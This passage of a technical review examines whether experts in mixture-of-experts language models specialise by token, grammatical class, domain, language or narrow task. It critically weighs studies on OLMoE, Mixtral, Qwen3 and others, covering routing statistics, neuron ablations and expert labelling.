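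Because routes settled early in training, Xue and colleagues proposed removing the trainable router after the initial warm-up. They also proposed computing the feed-forward layer in parallel with attention. The router would then lack the context that attention gathers in the same layer, but this would matter little if routing hardly depended on context. They also found that each token tended to go to the same few experts in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral, and attributed the difference to Mixtral's likely origin as an upcycled model.

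### Routing paths and grammatical class

The token lists don't show whether experts respond to grammar or to the particular words in a grammatical class. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) examines this question in six models, using 5,000 English sentences with a grammatical label for every word. Its first measure is the share of a class's routing, such as that of nouns, that goes to the $k$ experts in a layer that receive the most tokens from that class, where $k$ is the number of experts the router selects per token. This share is averaged over layers and classes. With $N$ experts in a layer, even routing would produce a share of $k/N$.

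Their second measure uses a token's whole path, the list of experts selected for it in every layer. They trained a small neural network to predict which of 15 grammatical classes a token belongs to from its path alone, and tested it on tokens left out of training.

| Model | Experts per token | Share in the top $k$ experts | Share if even | Accuracy from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
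| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

All six models route grammatical classes unevenly. Punctuation is the clearest case. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handle 84.5 percent of it. The highest share in any layer is about 61 percent for nouns and 62 percent for verbs. Mixtral shows this unevenness even though its routing barely differs between biology and philosophy. The experts of a single model can therefore divide text by grammatical class while showing almost no preference for broad subjects.

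A high share could also arise if the same experts were used heavily for every class. To check for this, Antoine and colleagues compared the mix of classes that each expert receives with the mix in the whole corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The average divergence ranged from 0.21 in DBRX and 0.23 in Mixtral to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Experts therefore receive different mixes of classes, though Antoine and colleagues warn that it is hard to say what counts as a large divergence.

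Guessing each word's most common grammatical class, without looking at its sentence or at the model, is right 91 percent of the time, more often than the path classifier. Antoine and colleagues correctly point out that the path classifier has a harder task because it never sees the word. But the comparison also means that a path could predict grammatical class well by carrying information only about token identity. For example, a router that sent every "table" along one path and every "eat" along another would give the classifier enough information to separate most nouns from most verbs.

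Antoine and colleagues split their data by individual token, which adds to this concern because the same word could appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier could then have learned a common word's typical path and its usual class. The study does not report whether words that change class, such as "run" or "light", also change paths, a test that would be needed to separate grammar from identity.

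Oddly, OLMoE has the largest excess over even routing in the table, 36 percentage points, but the lowest accuracy. The classifier's design may explain this. Its input contained one number per selected expert, 64 numbers for Mixtral, so it probably treated expert 27 as more like expert 28 than expert 3, even though the numbering is arbitrary. This problem should get worse as the number of experts grows, and the three models with 60 or more experts do have the three lowest accuracies. The models' ranking is therefore weak evidence of which one routes most by grammar.

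Antoine and colleagues also retrained the classifier after removing layers from the start or the end of the path. In DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last ones. One would expect this if the path predicts grammatical class largely through token identity, which dominates the hidden state in the early layers.

### Families of words in OLMoE

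OLMoE provides the most detailed examples of experts tied to particular words. Muennighoff and colleagues applied their measure of vocabulary specialization to layer 7, counting only the highest-scoring expert for each token, so random routing would give 1.56 percent. The table shows the results for the current token and the next one.

| Expert | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | "Sunday" 100%, "Christmas" 100%, "Olympic" 100% | "days" 91%, "month" 88%, "week" 84% |
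| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "God" 90%, "Lord" 76% | "Jesus" 69%, "Lord" 68%, "God" 50% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "father" 72% | "mother" 35%, "boy" 29%, "girl" 28% |

Expert 43 receives many geographical terms, including 95 percent of occurrences of "Iraq" and 90 percent of "Lebanon". Expert 27, the most specialized in the layer, receives mainly characters outside the Latin alphabet, such as Cyrillic and Devanagari letters. Some experts specialize by the function of words more than by their meaning. Experts 23 and 48 both specialize in connecting words. Expert 23 receives 55 percent of occurrences of "Therefore" and 46 percent of "So", while expert 48 receives 41 percent of "Then". The two often process the same tokens.

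The highest percentages deserve some caution because Muennighoff and colleagues included tokens that occurred as few as ten times in their sample. A token that generally goes to an expert 80 percent of the time has about a one in nine chance of going there all ten times. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, some of the highest values will have reached 100 percent by chance. The overall pattern still holds, because chance would not explain why religious words go to one expert and family words to another.

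The pattern also holds for a sizeable part of the vocabulary. Muennighoff and colleagues looked at the token types in GitHub code that expert 0 received at least eight times, this time counting all eight experts selected for each token. About 40 percent of these types went to expert 0 almost every time. Mixtral showed weaker vocabulary specialization by the same measure, in line with what Xue and colleagues found for individual tokens.

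Many of OLMoE's experts handle words with related meanings, so token and domain specialization are less distinct than the early lists of commas and articles suggested. An expert for "God", "Lord" and "Holy" will be active in religious text. Muennighoff and colleagues trace such a link for expert 4, which tends to receive measurement terms such as "sq" and "GHz". These terms are common in scientific papers but rare in books, and the expert is correspondingly inactive on books. Such experts are associated with a recognizable domain, but they would not receive most of the tokens in a religious or scientific text, because articles, prepositions and punctuation would go to other experts.

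### Experts that follow the next word

OLMoE's routing shifts towards the next token in later layers, but at layer 7 the current token still tends to have more influence. The router picks expert 7 in 90 percent of cases when "God" is the current token and in 50 percent when it is the next token. The shift makes sense because the hidden state has to become a prediction by the final layer. Muennighoff and colleagues say the next token is still uncertain in the early layers.

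Whether an expert that follows the next token counts as a token specialist depends on whether the claim is about the current token or the predicted one. The current token is "New" in both "Happy New" and "She moved to New", but the model will probably predict "Year" in the first case and "York" in the second. A router that follows the prediction could therefore send the two occurrences of "New" to different experts. Someone could anticipate this from a table of experts for each predicted token, but not from a table for each current token.

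Such an expert can be described by a list of words, which supports the view that experts divide text by vocabulary. But whether the router selects it depends on the preceding words, so its routing is not independent of context in the sense that Xue and colleagues meant. The subject of a text can also affect the choice. After "the patient received a", the likely next words differ between a medical article and a novel set in a post office. Routing by predicted word would then differ between medicine and fiction even where the current tokens were identical.

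### The same word in different sentences

A more direct test of whether routing ignores context is to compare occurrences of the same word. In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) studied Switch Transformers, encoder-decoder models that select one expert per token, in versions with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They measured how similar the router's probabilities were for pairs of words and compared these similarities with existing data on meaning.

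One of their datasets contains pairs of sentences that share a word and records whether the word has the same meaning in both. Routing was more similar when it did. This effect was present throughout the encoder, where it grew in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and declined slightly towards the end. It was considerably smaller in the decoder. Routing similarity for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs overlapped a good deal, so many words took similar routes even when their meaning changed. This overlap is consistent with token identity strongly influencing routing and context adjusting it further.

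Another dataset contains human ratings of how similar two words are when each appears in a passage. Arnold and colleagues correlated these ratings with the similarity of the words' routing, first for the words alone and then with their passages. Context raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38 in the encoder, but only from 0.21 to 0.23 in the decoder. The decoder's results varied widely between versions, rising from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts but falling from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32, so it is hard to draw any conclusion about the decoder from this dataset. The dataset is also a less direct test than the sentence pairs, because only 8 percent of its pairs consist of the same word twice.

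Arnold and colleagues also compared the routing of isolated words with human ratings of how words are related. In the encoder, routing correlated more strongly with ratings of general association (0.31) than with ratings of strict similarity in meaning (0.19). Associated words such as "coffee" and "cup" may therefore share experts even though they mean different things. Expert 7 in OLMoE fits this tendency, since its words include "pray" and "Holy".

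These results come from an older design trained to fill in blanks, but routing in newer models that predict the next token also depends on context. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b sends "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, while later layers show less overlap. They believe OpenMoE's routing didn't depend on context because the model wasn't trained enough.

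Their result and Arnold and colleagues' show that context matters, but not how much of the routing a simple list of tokens would miss. Lasy and colleagues tested such lists in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, using the 100 tokens each expert received most often. They then predicted whether the router had sent the expert any of the highlighted tokens in a passage, answering "yes" if one of those tokens was on the expert's list. The average F1 was 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 in OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for answering "yes" every time.

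This is a poor result for the token view, but the test did not favour that view, because any expert's most frequent tokens are mostly common words, which hardly distinguish one expert from another. The scores for gpt-oss-20b barely changed with depth, ranging from 0.28 to 0.32 across five layers.

Some of the missing information is in the token just before. Lasy and colleagues had a language model turn the word statistics for gpt-oss-20b into written descriptions of each expert, then made the predictions from those descriptions. Descriptions based on single tokens scored 0.35. Adding the preceding token raised the score to 0.42, and descriptions based on features, which are recognizable properties that the researchers extracted from the hidden states, scored 0.49. The preceding token therefore gave about half of the improvement that features gave over single tokens. A router can depend on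 context this much by distinguishing "to run" from "a run", without any information about whether the text is about athletics or software.

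## Evidence that experts follow domain

Some experts receive far more tokens from one kind of text than they would by chance. The neurons that matter most inside the experts also differ by domain, even for the same tokens. However, a study of three models found that exam questions on very different subjects share nearly all their leading experts. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured routing at different positions and compared different kinds of text.

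### Scientific papers, code and web pages in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues found that many OLMoE experts received far more or far less than 12.5 percent of the tokens, the share expected by chance, in specific kinds of text such as scientific papers, code and books. In the most extreme case, an expert in the model's first layer (layer 0) received nearly all the tokens from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers.

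This expert must receive ordinary words from the papers as well as technical ones, since articles, prepositions and commas make up a good part of any English text. If its selection depended only on token identity, it would receive those same tokens in novels and news reports, and so be selected often there too. Context can affect selection even in layer 0, because attention runs before the router.

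The expert that receives nearly all of arXiv still handles mostly other text. ArXiv supplied about 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training data, or 0.5 percent. If the expert handles 12.5 percent of all tokens, arXiv papers make up only about 4 percent of the tokens it handles.

The same proportions help explain how strong domain preferences can coexist with a load-balancing loss. Web pages made up 95 percent of the training data, so a router can keep the penalty low by spreading web text evenly. Sending every arXiv token to the same eight experts would raise each expert's share of all tokens by less than half a percentage point. This would barely increase the penalty as long as each batch mixes many kinds of text.

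Muennighoff and colleagues also computed the penalty separately for several corpora, which gives a rough measure of how unevenly the model spreads each one across its experts. With eight experts per token, perfectly even routing would give 8. The penalty was 9.1 for C4 (a general web crawl), 13.9 for GitHub code and 14.5 for Wikipedia. Wikipedia covers a very wide range of subjects, so breadth of subject is not enough to make routing even. Its uniform style and formatting may affect routing as much as its subjects do.

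On the same text as OLMoE, Mixtral used its experts at close to chance rates across domains, a pattern similar to OpenMoE's nearly flat domain profiles. The difference between Mixtral and OLMoE must therefore come from the models. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that upcycling is the cause, but Mixtral also has far fewer experts per layer.

Even OLMoE doesn't have separate experts for every domain. In layer 7, code and arXiv papers often activate the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues infer from the domain profiles that OLMoE's experts hold little redundant knowledge, but routing counts can't establish this.

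### Languages and images

Differences between natural languages should be easy for a router to detect. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeekMoE on English books, French reading-comprehension questions and English mathematics problems. The model selects 6 of 64 experts for each token, so under uniform routing each expert would receive 9.4 percent of tokens. In each sample, a few experts were well above that level, while most showed little preference. The French and English samples differ in genre as well as language, so this comparison cannot separate the two. The translated texts that Xue and colleagues used with OpenMoE were a better test because they held the content fixed.

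Chaudhari and colleagues also tested how much the lower-ranked experts contribute. Using the highest-weighted expert alone, instead of all six, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 5 percent. The layer's output with one expert and with six had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, but both vectors include the same residual stream, which inflates the similarity. Still, the perplexity result suggests that much of a routing profile, which counts all six experts equally, reflects experts that hardly affect the prediction.

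Models that process pictures as well as text show a sharper division. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave three such models equal numbers of text tokens and image patches, the small squares into which a model divides a picture. If experts had no preference, about half of each expert's selections would come from text. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the experts formed two groups. One received almost only image patches, with text making up less than 5 percent of the selections for 462 experts. The other received more text than image patches, with text most often making up 60 to 65 percent of selections. The division was less clear in Kimi-VL, which Marsili and colleagues attribute to its having fewer experts.

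Within each modality, the analysis compared hidden states rather than expert selections. Each text token or image patch was matched with the others whose hidden states were most similar, to check whether they shared its label. Text tokens matched this way were more likely to share a part of speech than a dataset, while image patches were more likely to share a dataset than an average colour or a position in the picture.

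Because the router is a linear map of the hidden state, this makes domain routing easier for images than for text, but it does not show that the router uses the difference. Colour and position are also not the only visual properties that might distinguish a tissue slide from a satellite photograph. Texture, for example, could separate them without any information about medicine.

A test by Marsili and colleagues within a single image collection deals with part of this problem. They compared the experts activated by 200 classes of object and found that classes with related meanings shared more experts. Tabby cats and golden retrievers, for example, shared more experts than unrelated classes did, despite looking different. Across all 19,900 pairs of classes, the correlation between distance in meaning and expert overlap was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14 percent of the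 variation in overlap.

Marsili and colleagues then looked for domain experts without running any text or images through the model. Each expert's router weights form a vector of the same length as a hidden state, so the model's output layer can convert it into vocabulary scores. They labelled an expert "medical" if at least nine of its ten highest-scoring tokens were related to medicine, and did the same for mathematics and satellite imagery. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this gave 23 medical, 44 mathematics and 34 satellite imagery experts. Images from each domain activated the matching experts most. Text did too, but less clearly for mathematics.

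These labels were of some use in choosing which experts to fine-tune. Marsili and colleagues fine-tuned only the labelled experts for a domain, along with parts of the model that all domains share, and compared the results with fine-tuning the same number of random experts. The labelled experts reached 64.6 percent against 60.8 on mathematics and 53.7 against 52.0 on medicine, but only 51.9 against 51.3 on satellite imagery. When the random draw excluded the labelled experts, the random experts matched the labelled ones on mathematics. The labels can therefore identify experts that are useful to train for a domain, but training other experts may work just as well.

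### Important neurons in six models

The most detailed evidence that computation depends on the domain of a text comes from Zhou and colleagues, who looked inside the experts. They studied OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models, giving each neuron an importance score for each domain $D$:

$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p(t)\, a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, and $p(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert, which is zero if the router does not select that expert. The vector $w_i$ is what the neuron adds to the layer's output per unit of activation, and $\|w_i\|$ is its length. Suppose the router selects a neuron's expert for only one token, with a weight of 0.5. If the neuron's activation on that token is 3 and its vector has length 2, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A neuron can therefore score high because it responds strongly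 or because the router uses its expert often.

Zhou and colleagues collected nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each supplied one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code supplied free text only. They split the 128 documents in each group in half, selected the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer, and measured how many of these neurons two samples shared. Depending on the model, two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, while different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Random sets would share about 6 percent.

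The gap is wide partly because of how Zhou and colleagues chose the samples. Both halves of a group came from the same datasets, so they shared question formats and stock phrases as well as a subject. The 35 percent overlap between free text and multiple-choice questions in the same category is a fairer figure, because those pairs come almost entirely from different datasets. The remaining pairs of groups overlapped by about 15 percent on average, so sharing a subject or language roughly doubled the overlap.

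Language seems to matter especially in OLMoE, where Chinese free text and Chinese exam questions had the largest overlap of any two groups, at 61 percent. In the other five models, the two medical groups overlapped most.

### The same tokens in different domains

Different vocabulary could still explain much of this, as in the earlier example of brackets in code and novels. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recomputing the scores using only token types that occurred in every sample. Because the samples included Chinese text and computer code, only 6 to 11 types remained, depending on the model. Most were presumably punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. Together they made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. The table shows the percentage of top neurons that two samples shared.

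| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared types only | Different groups, shared types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 85.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 73.6 | 36.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 71.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 72.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 72.8 | 30.1 |

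In OLMoE, holding the token types fixed doubled the overlap between different groups, from 23.68 to 48.24 percent, so vocabulary accounts for a good part of the difference between domains. But the overlap between two halves of the same group was still 85.66 percent, a gap of 37 percentage points, compared with 51 when all tokens were included. In the other models, 82 to 91 percent of the original gap remained.

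A clear gap remains in this test, though it should nearly vanish if token identity alone determined which neurons matter. The remaining gap is an upper limit on the effect of context, because the test fixes which token types appear but not their proportions. If most of the shared tokens in code are line breaks and most in medical text are commas, the two domains will have different important neurons even in a model that ignores context. Weighting every token type equally in each domain would remove this difference.

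The relevant context might also be just the previous token, which for a comma in Chinese text is usually a Chinese character. The test is therefore stronger evidence that routing depends on context than that it depends on subject.

### From important neurons to routing

Zhou and colleagues compared the neuron scores with routing, since the scores do not directly show that the router sends domains to different experts. They first looked for experts with unusually many neurons that ranked highly in exactly one group of text. If medicine accounts for 10 percent of these neurons in a layer but 30 percent of those in one expert, that expert is enriched for medicine by a factor of three. They then used the other half of the documents to measure how much more often the router selected each expert for a domain than for the other eight.

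The table shows how much of the routing went to the experts enriched for a domain, averaged over domains and layers. The last two columns give the median correlation between an expert's enrichment and the router's preference for that expert.

| Model | Enriched experts, share of all experts | Share of routing in their own domain | Share of routing in other domains | Correlation | Correlation, adjusted for expert use |
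|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 40.1% | 14.1% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| OLMoE | 17.5% | 30.1% | 16.6% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 32.1% | 11.4% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3% | 26.5% | 22.9% | 0.37 | 0.16 |

In OLMoE, the experts enriched for a domain receive about 1.7 times an even share of that domain's routing and roughly an even share elsewhere. The experts in Qwen1.5-MoE show hardly any preference. Most of the models show clear average preferences, though far weaker than the arXiv expert's. Even in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 60 percent of a domain's routing goes to experts that are not enriched for it.

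The method itself produces part of the correlation. A neuron accumulates a score only when the router selects its expert, so an expert that receives more medical tokens tends to have more neurons that rank highly for medicine. Zhou and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 but stayed positive in every model. So an expert's neurons tend to respond more strongly, per token, to the domains that the router sends to it more often.

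The distribution of these neurons also explains why a domain can be hard to see in an expert's routing profile. The 10 percent of experts with the most top neurons for a domain hold 42 to 74 percent of them, and the rest are in other experts. The same expert can also hold important neurons for several domains.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models need a domain's top neurons. Removing the top 10 percent for code reduced scores on two programming tests to nearly zero in all six models. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from solving 87 percent of HumanEval problems to solving none. Removing a random 10 percent of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points, so the damage depended on which neurons they removed.

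The experiments tested each altered model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons had been removed. The removed sets also included neurons that other domains rely on, so removing the code neurons may have ruined the model's ability to write anything. The results are good evidence that these neurons matter for code, but showing that they are needed specifically for code would require evidence that the model's other abilities survive their removal.

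The Chinese results also suggest that format matters. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the top neurons for Chinese free text lowered the score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 84 to 77 percent, while removing the top neurons for Chinese exam questions lowered it to 37 percent.

### Experts that recur in every subject

The committee study by Wang and colleagues is the main evidence against domain specialization. The average Jaccard overlap between exam subjects was about 0.87 in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Overlap varied most across layers in Qwen3. In its least uniform layer the average was 0.53, so two subjects typically shared five or six of their eight leading experts, still far more than random sets would share.

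To identify a committee, Wang and colleagues first kept the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the domains. From these they chose the experts with the best combinations of high average rank and stability. The committees had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5 percent of the router's weight.

The router gives nearly all its weight to a few experts for any token, so that percentage is less remarkable than it sounds. If four experts are always among the six selected, and all six have equal weights, the four receive 67 percent of the weight.

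| Model and layer | Committee size | Experts per token | Committee's share of weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 | 6 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |

The committee appears dominant mostly because its members are selected almost every time. The recurrence of the same experts across subjects still needs an explanation.

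Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a token-level analysis of OLMoE and Qwen3. Committee members repeatedly received question words such as "Which" and "What", question marks, and common words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols and financial terms went to many different experts depending on context. The committee could therefore consist largely of experts for the words that all exam questions share, with subject matter affecting which other experts the router selects. Wang and colleagues propose such a division between a core and a periphery, but their evidence is a case study of a few tokens.

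Before forming a committee, Wang and colleagues checked that the router weights for questions in one domain were closer to one another than to those for questions in other domains, and dropped any domain that was not distinctive enough. All nine domains appear in the DeepSeek-V2-Lite results, so the full set of router weights seems to have distinguished the subjects to some extent, even though the leading experts were nearly the same across domains.

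The overlap is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues by default read the router only at the last token of each question. That token may be the same in every subject, but the paper does not give the prompt template. If the prompts did share an ending, the model was also about to produce a letter from A to D each time, so both the last token and the predicted token would favour the same experts across subjects.

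Wang and colleagues' supplementary test on web text compares languages rather than subjects. They put the ten languages into four groups: European, Asian, Arabic, and a mixture of English and Russian. With only four groups, an expert meets the 80 percent rule only if it ranks in the top six for all of them, and at least one expert did in each layer they report. The router therefore does not divide its experts cleanly by language, which agrees with what Zoph and colleagues found in their multilingual model.

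However, the committees for web text and exam questions shared at most one expert in any layer. In layer 19, the committee for exam questions was experts 4, 14, 47 and 61, and the one for web text was experts 4, 6, 22 and 25. If a domain is a broad kind of text, exam questions and multilingual web pages are different domains, and their leading experts differ a good deal. It is more accurate to describe the committees as stable across subjects within one format than as independent of domain.

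Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues looked at the last token of exam questions and found that subjects shared nearly all their leading experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at whole documents and found that the experts enriched for a domain received 40 percent of that domain's routing but only 14 percent of the routing in other domains. Besides token position, the studies differ in their text, which was more varied in Zhou and colleagues' work and included code and Chinese. Measuring the routing at every token of the exam questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from position alone.

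### What happens when the committee is masked

Wang and colleagues ran their masking test on 11 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one at a time, and rescaled the router weights of the remaining experts. Accuracy fell sharply in every case.

The damage does not depend on how much of the router's weight they removed, as the following layers show.

| Masked layer | Experts masked | Their share of weight | Correct answers |
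|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | 66% | 17% |
| 9 | 3 | 57% | 11% |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 9% |
| 11 | 3 | 61% | 10% |
| 19 | 4 | 71% | 7% |
| 21 | 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 26 | 2 | 35% | 3% |

Masking one expert in layer 21 did more damage than masking four in layer 3, and the results for layers 9, 10 and 11 were almost the same although the number of masked experts varied. Depth predicts the damage much better than the committee's size or weight does. This would be odd if the damage depended on each committee's particular function, which suggests that something common to all the tests, perhaps the rescaling of the remaining weights, caused part of the damage.

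With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 percent of the questions but got only about 5 percent of those right. Random guessing among four choices would get about 25 percent right. Masking therefore seems to have disrupted how the model produces an answer, or how the test read it, in addition to any loss of knowledge or reasoning.

The masking test did not compare these experts with random experts or with experts used equally often, so it cannot separate these side effects from the committee's importance. It therefore does not show that the model needs these experts more than others.

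## Accounts between token and domain: narrow tasks and mixed features

An expert might specialize in something narrower than a domain but more abstract than a list of words. Two groups proposed versions of this idea in 2026. Herbst and colleagues hold that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas. Lasy and colleagues hold that an expert handles a bundle of largely unrelated fine-grained features. Both groups reject "biology expert" and "comma expert" as typical descriptions, but they disagree about whether one short phrase can describe an expert.

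### Superposition and sparse routing

Both accounts build on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, where activity in one feature looks like weak activity in others, but this does little harm when the features are rarely active together. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated features) rather than monosemantic (they respond to only one).

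Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition by training toy models to compress 100 numbers, each representing a feature, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They compared a single network with mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts that had the same 20 dimensions in total. Models with more experts had less superposition because features sent to different experts cannot interfere with each other. However, the single network always reconstructed its input best.

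Herbst and colleagues take this as a reason to expect clean experts in real models. Lasy and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about routing. If only features in the same expert interfere, the router should send features that rarely occur together, such as medical conditions and electronic components, to the same expert. The toy models cannot show which features share an expert, because their features were independent and no two were more closely related than any others.

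### Probing single neurons

To test real models, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, a method that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a token is a verb, from activations inside a model. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. Herbst and colleagues chose the neurons whose average activation $h_j$ differed most between tokens with the property ($y = 1$) and tokens without it ($y = 0$):

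$$a_j = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0] \,\big|$$

If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with 64, that neuron is closely tied to the property. If the probe needs dozens of neurons, the information is spread across many neurons.

The study compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as capital letters. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, balanced between positive and negative cases. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert. They reported the best layer or expert for each concept.

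Single neurons in the best experts often reached nearly perfect F1 scores, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar total size and uses seven times as many parameters per token as OLMoE. Models that route each token to a smaller share of their experts scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

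However, picking the best result favours models with more experts to choose from, and the models with the sparsest routing also have the most experts.

| Model | Share of experts used per token | Experts searched for each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | about 9% | about 1,800 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | about 6% | about 3,000 |
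| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 |

The dense models had only 16 to 36 layers each. Suppose that every probe, whether on a layer or an expert, has a true accuracy of 90 percent. The test set is a quarter of the tokens. A dense layer therefore has 1,250 test tokens, and the best of 32 layers would score about 92 percent by luck. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens on average, so it has only 156 test tokens, and the best of 1,024 experts would score about 97 percent. In Qwen3, with 78 test tokens per expert, at least one of the 6,144 experts would probably score 100 percent. Real experts are not equally good or independent, so this example shows only that luck could produce a gap of this kind. The paper describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the best expert.

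Keeping only the tokens routed to an expert can also raise the score. If 95 percent of those tokens are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before this filtering but do not mention balancing them again afterward. A fairer comparison would choose the best expert on one balanced sample and score it on another.

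Even a perfect probe score would not show that a neuron responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to affect the score. The probing results therefore make it plausible that sparse routing produces neurons that respond to fewer features, but leave the size of the advantage uncertain.

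### One label for each expert

Herbst and colleagues reason that an expert with clean neurons and a related set of tokens should have a job that one can describe. To find it, they ran two million tokens of The Pile through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. They ranked the snippets for each expert by the largest update that the expert wrote into the residual stream:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s} \; p_i(x)\, \| E_i(x) \|$$

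Here $p_i(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $i$ on token $x$, and $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output. They kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, 20 of these and the tokens that the expert's output promoted, and it proposed one label of 3 to 12 words. The same model then used the label to judge 20 new snippets, ten from the expert's remaining top snippets and ten from other experts in the layer.

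They labelled nearly 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. But the snippets behind these scores are extreme cases. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, so the top 40 are 0.06 percent of them. An OLMoE expert handles about four tokens in an average snippet, and almost none of these tokens were used to write the label or test it.

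Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert's label predicts its effect on new text. They chose ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 test cases for each expert. Every case had a trigger word, where the router should select the expert, and a target word that the expert should promote. For an expert labelled as predicting the mechanics of role-playing games, one sentence ended with "add your Strength", and the target was "modifier". In most cases, the expert ranked first or within the top eight of its layer by its direct contribution to the target's score. The router left the expert unselected in 80 percent of tests on prompts written for other experts.

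The most convincing result is that the router consistently selected the experts at their trigger words, since random routing would select a given expert only 12.5 percent of the time. The other figures are weaker evidence. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so almost any selected expert that helps the target word will be in the top eight. Random routing would also leave an expert out on 87.5 percent of unrelated prompts, slightly more than the 80 percent observed. The test confirms that the labels identify some of an expert's uses, but it does not measure how many others it has.

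### Roles by depth

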